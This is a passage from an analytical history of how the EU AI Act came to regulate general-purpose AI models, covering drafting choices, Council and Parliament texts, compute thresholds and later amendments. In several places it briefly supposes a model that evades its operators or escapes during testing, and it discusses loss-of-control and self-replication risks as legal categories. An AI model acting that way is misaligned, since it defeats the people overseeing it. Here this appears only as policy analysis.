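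The drafters expected the technology to change. Mazzini recalled in an interview with Samila (2024), *Artificial intelligence in Europe*, that keeping the law relevant had worried them from the beginning, in 2019 and 2020. They prepared mainly for new uses, by letting the Commission extend Annex III. Mazzini confirmed that the first proposal had no rules on foundation models, and said that Parliament and the Council added them because of ChatGPT. His account simplifies the history, since the Council had drafted a clause on general-purpose systems a year before ChatGPT appeared.

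GPT-3 also came out at an awkward time for the Commission, which by the summer of 2020 had published a framework and received more than a thousand responses, but still had to write an impact assessment and get its departments to agree on a text. The framework was built around uses, so a model without a set purpose did not fit it. Officials may simply have kept the framework they had, but this is an inference, and Mazzini did not give it as a reason.

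The narrowness of AI systems at the time does not explain why the framework left out catastrophic risk. A specialised program can be extremely dangerous. A drug-discovery model, for example, later generated candidate chemical weapons. The Commission could have put chemistry or biology on its list of high-risk uses without knowing anything about language models.

### What EU law allowed

The EU can legislate only where its treaties give it the power. Most of the AI Act rests on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets the EU harmonise national rules so that goods and services can move freely within the single market. The recitals of the European Commission's proposal add Article 16, on personal data, as the basis for the limits on live biometric identification by the police. Mazzini gave Samila the same economic reason for the law, saying that a common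 framework would prevent barriers between member states and give companies legal certainty.

Article 114 does not give the EU a general power to regulate the market. For that reason, the EU's Court of Justice struck down a directive in 2000 that banned most tobacco advertising. A law based on the article has to remove real obstacles to trade or distortions of competition, or prevent likely ones. The treaties also leave national security to the member states.

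The Commission could have covered general-purpose models despite these limits. The final Act does so, and its main legal basis is still Article 114. EU lawmakers had used this article, or its predecessor, for comparable rules before 2021. The EU's 2006 chemicals regulation generally requires companies that make or import at least a tonne of a substance a year to register it and supply safety data, even if their customers use it in hundreds of products. A 2019 regulation restricts the sale to the public of chemicals that can be used in homemade bombs, and requires sellers to report suspicious purchases. The EU could therefore use its single-market powers to regulate an ingredient with many uses and to limit criminals' access to dangerous materials.

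National security makes little difference to this. Member states decide how to run their armies and intelligence services, but the EU may still regulate a commercial product that a terrorist could misuse.

EU law influenced the draft more by offering a familiar model than by ruling out alternatives. Product-safety law was the obvious template for a single-market law about a risky technology. Under product-safety law, lawmakers set broad requirements, and standards bodies turn them into technical specifications. The manufacturer checks its product against these and attaches a CE mark, and national authorities inspect what is on sale. Mazzini told Samila that relying on standards kept technical detail out of the Act and let engineers go on developing solutions. Kutterer compared the AI provider's position in this scheme to a manufacturer's.

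Besides the procedure, the Commission borrowed its definition of intended purpose, which closely follows the one in the EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices. Both definitions rely on the maker's instructions and sales material. A company that makes heart monitors knows what they are for, and if one fails, the patient is harmed. A law modelled on rules for such products will naturally focus on what a system is for and whom it might hurt. The Commission's impact assessment also divided its legal background into fundamental rights, product safety and liability, all of which deal mostly with harm to particular people.

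While Parliament was still working on its position, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, described the draft AI Act as "trammelled" by EU constitutional and single-market law. It also found the Act's reliance on existing forms of regulation understandable. Both points are fair, but officials still chose the form of regulation they found convenient.

The treaties come closer to explaining two details of the draft. Mazzini pointed out that only the legislature may decide the essential elements of a law, so the Commission could not give itself the power to regulate any dangerous technology it discovered later. Article 7 therefore needed some limit, though not necessarily a limit to eight fixed areas. Single-market law also usually starts to apply when a product goes on sale, which left out a model that evades its operators during a test before sale. The EU does regulate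 laboratory work with genetically modified micro-organisms, but under its environmental powers.

### Trust as a way to get people to use AI

In Spence's *The inside story of the EU's AI Act*, an interview that an investment firm published as a first-person statement by Mazzini, he recalled that the "dominant thinking" during the drafting was that people, companies and governments would be more likely to adopt AI if the law assured them that it was safe and fair. *Gabriele Mazzini*, a profile by the consultancy EY, has a shorter version: "If you can trust that the technology won't harm you, then you'll adopt it." Both are recollections, but the White Paper's stated aim of promoting uptake while addressing risks is evidence from the time.

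A Commission that thinks this way will concentrate on harms that put people off using AI, such as unfair rejection by a recruitment program, and leave most other uses alone. The proposal follows this pattern. According to Kutterer, the Commission estimated that only 5 to 15 per cent of AI applications would be high-risk, and cited the figure in reply to critics who thought it was regulating a young market too heavily.

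EU institutions had treated other technologies similarly. Casiraghi (2023), a historian of ethics bodies in the EU and the United States, traced the approach to the arguments over biotechnology in the early 1990s. The Commission wanted a competitive biotechnology industry, but many citizens feared the risks, particularly in farming. In 1991 the Commission set up a six-member group to advise it on the ethics of biotechnology and to inform the public. A Green member of the European Parliament wrote in 1992 that many public-interest groups saw it as a "tranquilizer pill for public opinion". The European Group on Ethics, whose statement on AI was the HLEG's first theoretical input, succeeded the group in 1997.

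Casiraghi found a common story in the AI documents of the Commission, Parliament's legal affairs committee and the HLEG. In this story, rapid technological change is inevitable or necessary and brings great opportunities and unpredictable risks, so institutions must reduce the harm to individuals. The discussion is about how to introduce the technology responsibly, and rarely about whether a developer should build a particular system at all, although the bans in Article 5 of the Act are an exception. Casiraghi studied ethics bodies, not the drafting of the Act, so his history supports Mazzini's account only indirectly.

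The wish to encourage uptake explains the light duties on most uses, but it is a poor reason for placing none on model suppliers. Only a few companies sold general-purpose models in 2021, so requiring them to document their models would have added little to the cost of the law. It would also have helped small European firms, such as the recruitment start-up in Lyon, that had to vouch for a model they knew little about. Customers have little reason to trust a product if its provider can't find out how the main component works.

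Fear of driving companies away doesn't seem to have been decisive either. Mazzini recalled that the possibility of firms relocating because of the rules came up "more in passing than in strategy". He now thinks the law is too broad and complex, and would have preferred to start sector by sector, with a very limited set of high-risk uses. That would have stayed close to the approach that left general-purpose models out.

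### What the Commission asked the public

The Commission opened its public consultation on the day it published the White Paper. Respondents were asked to rate six concerns on a form, which AmCham EU, a lobby group for American companies, reproduced with its answers in *Consultation on the White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020). None of the concerns referred to the scale of a harm, whether it was reversible, or risks from future systems. "AI may endanger safety" was broad enough to include a catastrophe, but a respondent worried about a car crash would have given the same answer as one worried about an epidemic.

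In a later question, respondents could choose which risks product-safety law should spell out more clearly: cyber risks, personal security risks, risks from a loss of connectivity, or mental health risks. A large cyberattack would count as a cyber risk, but again the form did not distinguish it from a stolen password. Respondents could also name the "AI application or use" that worried them most, which was hard to answer for anyone mainly worried about a model with no particular use. They could explain in a box of 500 characters, roughly 80 words, or attach a document.

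The answers to the consultation reflected the questions it asked. Wahl (2020) reported in *Commission*, a news item for the European criminal law journal eucrim, that 90 per cent of participants feared violations of fundamental rights. According to the European Commission's final report, *Public consultation on the AI White Paper* (2020), 78 per cent of those who answered the question on product safety chose cyber risks and 77 per cent chose personal security. Loss of connectivity came last, with 43 per cent.

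Respondents also raised other subjects in their own words. The Commission listed "a loss of control or choice" among the additional safety risks they mentioned. This probably referred to people's control over their own decisions, because it appears next to profiling, manipulation and automated decisions. In the position papers, civil society organisations argued that the law should consider risks to society at large as well as to individuals. Some academics suggested a database of AI incidents.

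The Commission's report doesn't mention general-purpose systems or catastrophes, even though the Centre for the Governance of AI and the group around Belfield had written about both. Officials had to condense more than 400 position papers into a few pages, so they had to leave most of the material out. But a colleague who read only the report would have learned about people's concerns over discrimination, biometric surveillance and red tape, and not about anyone's concerns over GPT-3.

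The Commission had already chosen the framework when it wrote the questionnaire, so the questionnaire can't have caused it. At most, the form made officials less likely to notice a reason to change course. They were evidently able to change other things. Academics and civil society both complained that dividing AI into high and low risk was too simple, and some organisations recommended more levels, along the lines of a German scheme. The form had no box for this suggestion either, but the 2021 proposal had more levels. The Commission may have added them independently.

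Public support for the White Paper's method was also limited. Only 449 of the 1,215 participants gave an opinion on its definition of high-risk AI, and 59 per cent of them, about 265 people, agreed with it.

### What the experts believed

Scepticism about AGI was common among the Commission's advisers, but the Commission could not have mistaken it for a consensus. The HLEG's final guidelines recorded that many members considered the longer-term scenarios unrealistic. Smuha wrote that it was widely disputed whether anyone could build such systems at all, though several researchers thought it essential to draw attention to their possible consequences. Parliament's four essayists had been similarly divided in 2018.

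Some people called the subject a distraction because talking about it took time away from harms that were already happening. They could hold this view even if they thought AGI was possible. The Open Society European Policy Institute came close to it in 2020, when it told the Commission not to miss the chance to deal with existing harms. Even Avin and Belfield of CSER had advised the HLEG to avoid stories about a robot apocalypse. An official who followed either piece of advice would have concentrated on current uses and the people they affect.

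Smuha's account also helps explain why individual rights became so central. The HLEG's members came from different professions, and even basic words like "bias" meant different things to a computer scientist and an ethicist. The group also had only nine months to finish its guidelines, with a second report due soon afterwards. According to Smuha, starting from fundamental rights was an important step towards common ground, because human rights are one of the few moral frameworks with a claim to universal acceptance. Several commenters on the draft guidelines asked for more emphasis on how ethical problems depend on the context in which a system operates, and the group tried to provide it. The experts were thus able to agree on the importance of rights and context while they were failing to agree on AGI.

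However, two members complained that the Commission had written the White Paper without direct input from the group, so the group's disagreements may have influenced policy less than its published texts did. Doubts about AGI were also no reason to overlook GPT-3, which a company was already selling. A sceptic could have dismissed conscious machines as a fantasy and still said that suppliers of language models should document their training data. Expert opinion therefore explains the absence of rules on loss of control much better than the absence of rules on general-purpose models.

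### What companies wanted

The 2020 consultation has the best figures on how companies differed from everyone else before the Commission wrote its draft.

| Respondents | Saw a need for new legislation | Wanted to limit new duties to high-risk AI |
|---|---|---|
| All | 42% | 43% |
| Citizens | 56% | 39% |
| All business and industry | 19% | 55% |
| Small and medium-sized companies | 41% | 53% |
| Large companies | 11% | 63% |

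The European Commission's chart for the second question reverses the overall result in the text, showing 31 per cent in favour of the limit and 43 per cent against. The text is probably right, because more than 31 per cent of citizens and more than 31 per cent of businesses supported the limit, and Wahl reported the same result as the text.

AmCham EU, explaining the companies' position, wanted regulators to judge each use by itself, not the "broad class of application or technology" to which it belonged. It also argued that nobody involved in making an AI system should be liable for problems they had not known about or been able to influence. A company that sells a general-purpose model for unspecified uses could make this argument about nearly everything its customers do.

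The Commission's proposal matched the first of these wishes, but AmCham sent its answers on 14 June 2020, four months after the White Paper had defined risk by sector and use, so it was supporting an approach the Commission had already chosen. Companies may have influenced that choice earlier, in private meetings or through the HLEG, and their numbers in the HLEG make this plausible. However, the best-documented case of industry pressure there concerned the red lines, which were about prohibiting uses.

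Large companies also lost some important arguments. Only 11 per cent of them saw a need for new legislation, but the Commission proposed a binding law. Business respondents objected to the White Paper's exceptions to its sector test, such as the one that made recruitment software high-risk in every sector, but the Commission still put recruitment on the high-risk list. These defeats are evidence that industry did not simply dictate the draft.

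The evidence of lobbying over models is much stronger for 2023. *Byte by byte* (2023), a report by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence in the EU, drew on internal documents and lobbying data. It found that technology companies had disproportionate and often top-level access to decision-makers that year, and concluded that they had largely prevented requirements for foundation models that the group considered necessary. Parliament had by then proposed such requirements, so the companies had something specific to oppose. In 2020 and early 2021 the Commission had not proposed any, and companies that wanted to keep models out of the law had little to do except agree with its focus on uses.

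## How did general-purpose models enter the Act between 2021 and 2024?

The Council first added general-purpose AI to the draft law in November 2021, in order to exempt it. The country holding the Council's presidency, which rotates among member states every six months, drafts the compromises. Slovenia wrote the exemption, France replaced it with duties six months later, and the Czech Republic postponed them. Parliament and then Spain, which chaired the final negotiations, turned those duties into rules on the models themselves.

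### Slovenia's exemption

In a progress report of 22 November 2021, the Slovenian presidency raised the problem that when a company builds general-purpose technology into its own product, the technology's supplier might have little or no influence over whether the product follows the rules. The model company is in this position with the recruitment firm in Lyon. The presidency concluded that the supplier should have no duties.

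The Slovenian presidency's draft of 29 November described general-purpose systems as those "able to perform generally applicable functions", such as recognising speech, answering questions and translating. Under its new Article 52a, selling or using such a system would not by itself bring it under the Act. Anyone who sold it under their own name for a regulated purpose, or built it into a regulated system, would count as the provider and take on the provider's duties. The original supplier would have none unless it had specified the regulated purpose itself.

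Article 52a would also have made anyone who "uses" a general-purpose system for a regulated purpose its provider, settling a question the Commission had left open. An employer who pasted CVs directly into a language model would then have had to document and assess a model it could not inspect.

The legal scholar Lilian Edwards criticised this arrangement in an opinion for the Ada Lovelace Institute, excerpted in *AI Act and Open Source*, a timeline by Open Future, an organisation that promotes open digital resources. She argued that the Council had let off Amazon, Google and Microsoft. These companies controlled the models and training data and had the money to test them, while their customers had no right to see the data or demand changes. Brussels Privacy Hub's *How the EU Council is rewriting the AI Act* also described the draft as taking general-purpose systems out of the law's scope.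 The presidency asked suppliers to cooperate with customers "as appropriate", but only in a recital, as the Commission had done.

### France puts duties on the supplier

France reversed the approach on 13 May 2022 in the Council of the EU's *Proposition de Règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil* (2022). France deleted Article 52a and added three articles, 4a to 4c, for general-purpose systems that "may be used" as high-risk systems or as components of them. A supplier would have to manage risks, check its training data, keep technical documentation, write instructions, make the system accurate and secure, assess its own compliance, and monitor the system after sale. It would also have to give its customers the information they needed to follow the law. The Lyon firm had no right to this information under the 2021 proposal.

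The duties did not include human oversight or the reporting of serious incidents. Leaving out oversight is understandable, because the Lyon firm designs the screen on which an employer overrides a ranking. But the article on oversight also required a stop button, one of the few rules in the proposal about keeping control of a system. A supplier whose model had started dropping the word "not" from summaries would have been required to look for such faults but not to report them.

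The French presidency also dealt with general-purpose systems' lack of an intended purpose. Where the rules for high-risk systems mentioned intended purpose, suppliers of general-purpose systems were to read it as "possible use" as a high-risk system. A company could no longer avoid duties by stating no purpose, but it would have to consider every listed use its model might serve, including exams, border control, court cases and credit scoring. Google had complained in 2021 that general-purpose suppliers could not comply, and this draft made that complaint much stronger. In a paper quoted by Open Future, the US government made the same complaint about the Czech revisions, calling the risk-management duties "very burdensome, technically difficult and in some cases impossible".

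Suppliers could still avoid the duties in two ways. Small and medium-sized companies were exempt, although a small company can train a powerful model. Any other company could avoid them by excluding high-risk uses in its instructions. The exclusion had to be made in good faith and did not count if the company had sufficient reason to expect misuse, so a supplier that knew its customers were building recruitment tools could hardly rely on it. A company that noticed "statistically significant trends of market misuse" had to act.

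This would not have helped against somebody trying to grow a virus, because one person's attempt would not be a statistically significant trend and making a biological weapon was not one of the listed high-risk uses. France had moved some duties from the Lyon firm to the model company, but they still concerned the harms the Commission had listed in 2021.

### The Council postpones the details

The Czech presidency kept the French approach in July 2022 but changed it in September. It rewrote Article 4b(1) to tailor the requirements to general-purpose systems (Council of the EU, 2022). The Commission would now use an implementing act, a detailed measure that needs the backing of national representatives, to specify how the requirements applied. It would first have to consult the public and assess the effects. According to the note sent to ministers, member states would "keep the final say".

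The Commission would have had 18 months from the law's entry into force to adopt this measure, or until February 2026 on the final Act's timetable. Kutterer wrote that the arrangement also avoided a clash in the Council between member states whose views were moving apart.

National ambassadors unanimously approved the text on 18 November 2022, twelve days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Ministers adopted it on 6 December as the Council's "general approach", its mandate for negotiating with Parliament. The Council of the EU's notice of the decision, *Transport, Telecommunications and Energy Council (Telecommunications), 6 December 2022* (2022), still describes the aim as safe and lawful AI that respects fundamental rights.

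The Council slightly improved the rule on misuse by dropping the word "statistically" and telling suppliers to consider how serious the misuse was, as well as how common. But elsewhere in the same text it weakened the general rules on risk management. It deleted the Commission's requirement to evaluate foreseeable misuse and limited the analysis to the foreseeable risks "most likely to occur" in view of the intended purpose. The Centre for the Governance of AI had objected to similar wording in the White Paper two years earlier, because catastrophes are usually unlikely. The implementing act might have corrected this for general-purpose systems, but nothing obliged the Commission to do so.

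### Parliament regulates the model itself

Parliament's two lead negotiators, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, proposed nothing on general-purpose AI in their draft report of April 2022. The legal affairs committee suggested limited duties later that year, before ChatGPT was released. The position Parliament adopted on 14 June 2023 went much further than the Council's.

Its new Article 28b covered foundation models, which it defined as models trained on broad data at scale, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. The duties applied regardless of how the model was used or distributed. According to Kutterer, the developer had to look for foreseeable risks to people's health, safety and rights, to the environment, and to democracy and the rule of law, and reduce them with the help of independent experts. It also had to document any risks it could not remove.

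These duties would have covered the model that could guide someone through growing a virus, because that is a foreseeable risk to health whether or not virology is listed as a high-risk use. Parliament also required appropriate levels of "corrigibility", meaning that people can correct a system, but did not define the word or say how a company should measure it. Still, this was a binding requirement about control that applied even to models without a high-risk use, both during development and after release.

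Parliament did not distinguish between large and small models, so a university that published a modest language model would have had the same basic duties as OpenAI. Hugging Face, GitHub, Wikimedia and others had asked the negotiators to exempt open-source models, which anyone can download and change, unless companies used them commercially or for high-risk purposes. According to Open Future, Parliament exempted open-source components but not foundation models. Kutterer pointed out that Parliament had put Article 28b in the part of the law on high-risk uses, which caused inconsistencies because a foundation model has no particular use.

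### Two tiers, and the dispute of November 2023

Negotiators from Parliament, the Council and the Commission first met on the evening of Parliament's vote. The Commission had left foundation models out of its 2021 proposal, but in early October 2023 it helped design the rules for them by orally proposing a compromise with two tiers. Basic duties would apply to all foundation models, and further duties to those with a significant impact. The French news service Contexte reported the proposal in an item that Open Future reproduces.

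The Spanish presidency developed the idea in a note of 17 October. Developers of all foundation models would have to document and test them and pass information to their customers. Developers of "very capable" models would also have to assess and reduce systemic risks, undergo independent audits, and let approved outside experts attack the models to find weaknesses. A new AI Office could suspend a model as a last resort. The presidency's examples of systemic risk were a "risk to life or public health at large" and damage to democracy through mass disinformation.

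It said that nobody could yet reliably predict or measure what such models could do, so it proposed a threshold based on the amount of computation used in training. A developer could argue that its model was less capable than that amount suggested, and the AI Office could add a model below the threshold if scientists warned about it.

In November, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules of this kind. In a joint paper, they argued that the risks lay in how people used AI and not in the technology itself, and proposed "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct. Developers would publish model cards, short descriptions of what a model can do and where it fails. The EU would impose no penalties at first but could introduce them later if companies repeatedly broke the codes.

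The three governments had an economic reason for this. Mistral in Paris and Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg were trying to compete with much larger American companies, and both opposed strict rules on models. It was also reasonable to object that the EU would be writing binding law for a technology whose tests were still immature, as the Spanish presidency had acknowledged. But the claim that risk lies in the use, on which Slovenia had also based its exemption, still did not account for a model that escapes during testing.

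The Spanish presidency's next draft, dated 28 November, contained what the presidency called "only very limited obligations". It dropped compulsory test attacks by outside experts and let companies follow codes of practice to show that they complied. This was a partial concession to the three governments. The duties stayed in the law, and a company that did not follow an approved code had to show the Commission that it complied in some other way.

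The draft also set two thresholds. The law would presume that a model had high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^26 FLOP, and that it had a significant impact on the market if at least 10,000 businesses in the EU had registered to use it. Outside estimates put GPT-4, the best-known advanced model of the time, at roughly 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so it would have fallen below the first threshold and probably qualified only through its number of business users.

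Negotiators lowered the threshold to 10^25 in the last days of the talks. They also settled most of the argument about open source. The Commission's draft of 6 December, *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), exempted models with publicly downloadable parameters from most duties, but not from the extra duties for models with systemic risk. The three institutions reached their deal on the night of 8 December. According to Open Future, France objected until early 2024 that the threshold was too low and the rules on disclosing training content were too broad. It then gave way, and the ambassadors approved the text unanimously.

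### The final rules

Article 3(63) of the Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many other systems or applications. The definition applies regardless of how the company releases the model or what purpose it states, but excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release. As a rough guide, recital 98 treats a model as sufficiently general if it has at least a billion parameters and was trained on a large amount of data by self-supervision, as GPT-3 was when it was trained to predict the next word.

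Under Article 53, the provider of any such model must:

- keep technical documentation of the model's training and testing, and give it to the authorities on request
- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits and to meet their own duties
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content used for training

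Providers of open-source models without systemic risk are exempt from the first two. The second matters most to the Lyon firm. The model company does not have to make the recruitment tool comply, but it can no longer refuse to describe the model to the firm. It may still protect its trade secrets.

The second tier depends on "systemic risk", which Article 3(65) defines as a risk specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", the series of companies that build on one another's products.

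The word "or" in the final definition probably matters a good deal. Kutterer, working from a leaked draft of 7 December, described a systemic risk as one with a significant market impact due to reach "and" with negative effects on health, safety and other interests. Under that earlier wording, a company might have argued that a dangerous model with only a few customers lacked the necessary reach.

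Kutterer also complained that the definitions were circular. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and systemic risks are those specific to high-impact capabilities. She noted that OpenAI had already found most of GPT-4's listed risks in its smaller predecessors, and asked whether those risks would still count as specific to advanced models. A company could argue that they don't, but the argument would be weak where a more capable model makes an old risk much worse, such as when a small model gives vague advice on viruses and a large one corrects a failed experiment.

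Article 55 gives providers of models with systemic risk four further duties. They must evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses; assess and reduce systemic risks; record and report serious incidents; and protect the model and the computers that hold it. The duty to assess and reduce risks explicitly covers those that arise from a model's development. The final Act defines a serious incident as one that has led to harm, whereas the Commission's 2021 proposal also included events that might have led to harm. A model that escapes during a test and does no damage could therefore fall outside the reporting duty.

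| Text | Who had duties for the general-purpose technology | What triggered them | Which harms counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slovenian presidency, November 2021 | Whoever gave it a regulated use | That use | Health, safety and fundamental rights |
| French presidency, May 2022 | The supplier, unless small or medium-sized | A possible high-risk use that the supplier had not excluded | The same |
| Council, December 2022 | The supplier, once an implementing act applied | The same | The same, with the analysis limited to the likeliest risks |
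| Parliament, June 2023 | The developer of any foundation model | Making the model available, whatever its use | The same, plus the environment, democracy and the rule of law |
| Spanish presidency, 28 November 2023 | The provider of any general-purpose model | Generality; for extra duties, mainly 10^26 FLOP or 10,000 business users | Added serious effects on society, including on national security and public health |
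| Final Act, 2024 | The provider of any general-purpose model | Generality; for extra duties, high-impact capabilities, presumed above 10^25 FLOP, or designation by the Commission | Added large-scale harm to public health, safety, public security, rights or society as a whole |

### Where GPT-3 falls

Article 51 presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP in total. Developers can estimate this figure with a simple formula:

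training computation ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, one multiplication and one addition. It then does about four more to work out how each parameter should change. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, and OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens:

6 × (1.75 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^11) ≈ 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP

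This is about a thirtieth of the threshold. The law would therefore not presume that GPT-3 posed a systemic risk, though its provider would still have the Article 53 duties that apply to general-purpose models. A model with ten times as many parameters, trained on ten times as much text, would take a hundred times as much computation, or about three times the threshold.

The choice of threshold made a large difference. According to Kutterer, negotiators discussed thresholds from 10^21 to 10^26 FLOP. Training GPT-3 took more than 300 times the compute of the lowest threshold, while the highest would have excluded GPT-4. France's fears for its own industry look exaggerated if they concerned existing models, since Mistral's first model, with 7 billion parameters, would have needed about 240 trillion training tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP. But France may have been thinking of the models Mistral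 hoped to build next.

Computation is a convenient measure because a developer can estimate it before training begins, when there is no model to test. But it is also crude, since smaller models trained on more and better data could already outperform larger ones, as Kutterer pointed out. She expected the threshold to become less useful over time. The Commission can adjust it by delegated act. It can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, and the provider of a model above it can argue that the model poses none. These provisions don't cover a specialised model like the drug-discovery program that suggested chemical weapons, because it isn't general-purpose.

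### Recital 110 and the draft of 2018

Weapons and loss of control appear in recital 110, but not in the definition of systemic risk. The recital's examples of such risks include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, such as making weapons easier to develop; help with cyberattacks; interference with critical infrastructure; "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent"; and models that copy themselves or train other models. The recital ends with the risk of a chain reaction that could affect "up to an entire city".

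Some of this closely resembles footnote 20 of the HLEG's draft guidelines of December 2018. The final Act includes the footnote's two main ideas, a loss of alignment and a system that creates another system, but leaves out AGI. The legislators wrote about abilities that developers can test for in a particular model, so they did not have to decide whether a machine could match people at everything, the question that had divided the HLEG.

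The HLEG had worried about autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets, and the Act still excludes military systems. Recital 110 is instead about a commercial model that helps a person make a weapon. That danger had no real counterpart in the 2018 list of concerns, although Avin and Belfield had raised malicious use in their reply to the list. The group's other two long-term examples, artificial consciousness and artificial moral agents, did not reappear.

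The wording of Recital 110 came from international texts rather than the HLEG, and the recital itself credits "international approaches". Most of its list of risks follows, nearly word for word, the voluntary code of conduct for developers that the G7 governments published on 30 October 2023. The phrase about control and alignment matches the declaration that the EU and 28 countries issued two days later at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England. European officials could now cite texts their own leaders had endorsed, whereas in 2019 they had only the HLEG's disputed footnote.

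Kutterer observed in January 2024 that some of these risks, such as self-replication, were still hypothetical. The HLEG had used much the same point to justify only further research. The Act requires providers of models above the threshold to assess and reduce reasonably foreseeable systemic risks, even if those risks have not yet caused harm.

The list appears only in a recital, but it helps courts and regulators interpret the articles. A company might argue, for example, that one customer's attempt to grow a virus is not a risk that spreads "across the value chain". That argument is hard to sustain because Recital 110 lists biological weapons as an example of such a risk. Loss of control therefore returned to the text as an example of the risks that a binding duty covers. But the final text omits Parliament's requirement that models be corrigible, which would have been in an article.

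### How much ChatGPT mattered

By the time ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, the Council had been drafting rules on general-purpose AI for a year and had moved from exempting suppliers to giving them duties. The US government, European software associations and ten civil society groups had all argued about those duties. However, Open Future, which documented the negotiations from an open-source point of view, describes the topic as "relatively marginal" before ChatGPT's release.

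Every text the Council wrote before ChatGPT treated general-purpose systems as possible components of high-risk products. A supplier that ruled out high-risk uses, and had no reason to expect misuse, had no further duties. In 2023 Parliament instead applied rules to the model itself, and by October the negotiators were discussing harm to public health and democracy without tying it to a particular product.

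ChatGPT made this shift much easier. It had over 100 million users by January 2023, according to Kutterer, so members of Parliament could try a general-purpose system themselves. The timing also helped, because Parliament was behind schedule and had not yet fixed its position, while the Council had already completed its own. In April 2023 the members leading the work on the Act published an open letter saying that AI was advancing faster than policymakers had expected and promising rules for foundation models.

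ChatGPT's influence is hard to separate from that of the events that followed. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and published an account of its dangers at the same time. A week later, the Future of Life Institute called for a pause in training more powerful models, and that autumn governments took up the subject at the G7 and at Bletchley Park. The language on weapons and self-replication came from the G7 and Bletchley Park, not from ChatGPT.

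The attention also strengthened the opposition. Mistral was founded in France in April 2023, during the investment boom that ChatGPT had set off, and by November the French government was arguing against binding rules on models. Eighteen months earlier, France had been the first country to propose such duties for suppliers.

Without ChatGPT, the Act would most likely have ended up close to the Council's text of December 2022. GPT-3's developer would have had to give the Lyon firm some information, under rules the Commission had not yet written. The developer of a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would have had duties only if the model could also be put to a high-risk use, such as screening CVs.

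## What did the original design leave behind in the law now in force?

The AI Act still classifies systems by use, as the Commission proposed in 2021, so a recruitment program is high-risk because employers use it to choose staff. The Act now also classifies models by capability, so a model can be classed as carrying systemic risk however its customers use it. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024), in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, called the Act a "hybrid regulation", meaning a product-safety law with some fundamental-rights rules added.

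A product and the model inside it can fall into very different categories. A spam filter has no high-risk duties even if it is built on the most powerful model available, but a CV program has all of them even if it is built on a small model whose developer has only the basic duties of Article 53.

### One recruitment tool under two sets of rules

The firm in Lyon is still the provider of a high-risk system under the final Act, but it can now ask its supplier for help. The model company must describe the model's abilities and limits to firms that build on it. Article 25(4), as reworded by *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* of 8 July 2026, also requires the two companies to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other assistance the firm needs. The article expressly covers AI models, including open-source general-purpose ones. Such agreements will be awkward in practice when a developer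 publishes a model for download, because it may never learn that the firm exists.

An employer who pastes CVs straight into a general-purpose chatbot is in a weaker position. Under Article 25, anyone who changes the purpose of such a system so that it becomes high-risk takes over the provider's duties. The original provider must then supply technical documentation, explain known failures and give access for testing, unless it has "clearly specified" that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. One sentence in the terms of use can therefore leave the employer with all the duties and no right to the original provider's help. The 2021 proposal also let a company limit its duties by what it wrote about its product.

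If the Lyon firm trains the model further on its own collection of CVs, it could in theory become a model provider too. This is unlikely because, as a rule of thumb under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that trained the original. For GPT-3, that would be about 10^23 FLOP, far beyond a small firm's budget.

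The model and the tool also have different supervisors. A French authority would supervise the Lyon firm, while the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the model rules, supervises the model company. If the model company sold its own recruitment tool, the AI Office would supervise both. National authorities still supervise some systems sold by model companies, including AI that serves as a safety component in a power grid.

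This division matters when, for example, a model update makes hundreds of products drop the word "not" from their summaries. In the December 2026 article *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler reported that the AI Office had opened a reporting channel for companies that build on other companies' models. If enough of them use it, one office can see that the faults have a common cause.

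The amending law of 2026 also relies on intended purpose in its definition of a safety component. A component performs a safety function only if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, so a system used solely for non-safety user assistance does not qualify. But another paragraph also covers any system whose failure would endanger health and safety. The program that summarises maintenance reports for electricity engineers is hard to classify under these rules, because it only assists its users, but an engineer could be killed if a summary left out the word "not".

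Lawmakers took a different approach when they banned AI that makes sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban covers both systems intended for this purpose and systems that lack reasonable safeguards and whose capabilities make such images a foreseeable, reproducible result. A company therefore can't avoid the ban just by advertising its image generator for another purpose. If the Commission had applied a similar test to a list of dangerous uses in 2021, it could have covered general-purpose models without creating a category for them.

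### The part added last applies first

The Act's rules on models have applied since August 2025, but its rules on high-risk uses, the core of the 2021 proposal, have not yet taken effect. They were due to start on 2 August 2026. The amending law, which entered into force six days earlier, postponed them.

| Rules | Date in the 2024 Act | Date now |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for new general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
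| Commission can enforce the model duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Duties for models on the market before August 2025 | 2 August 2027 | Unchanged |
| Duties for listed high-risk uses, such as recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The rules for general-purpose models were originally due to apply 12 months before those for high-risk systems, but the gap is now 28 months. In recital 40, the European Union explained that it delayed the high-risk rules because technical standards, guidance and the national supervisory authorities were late. Starting on time would have raised companies' costs by more than lawmakers thought justified.

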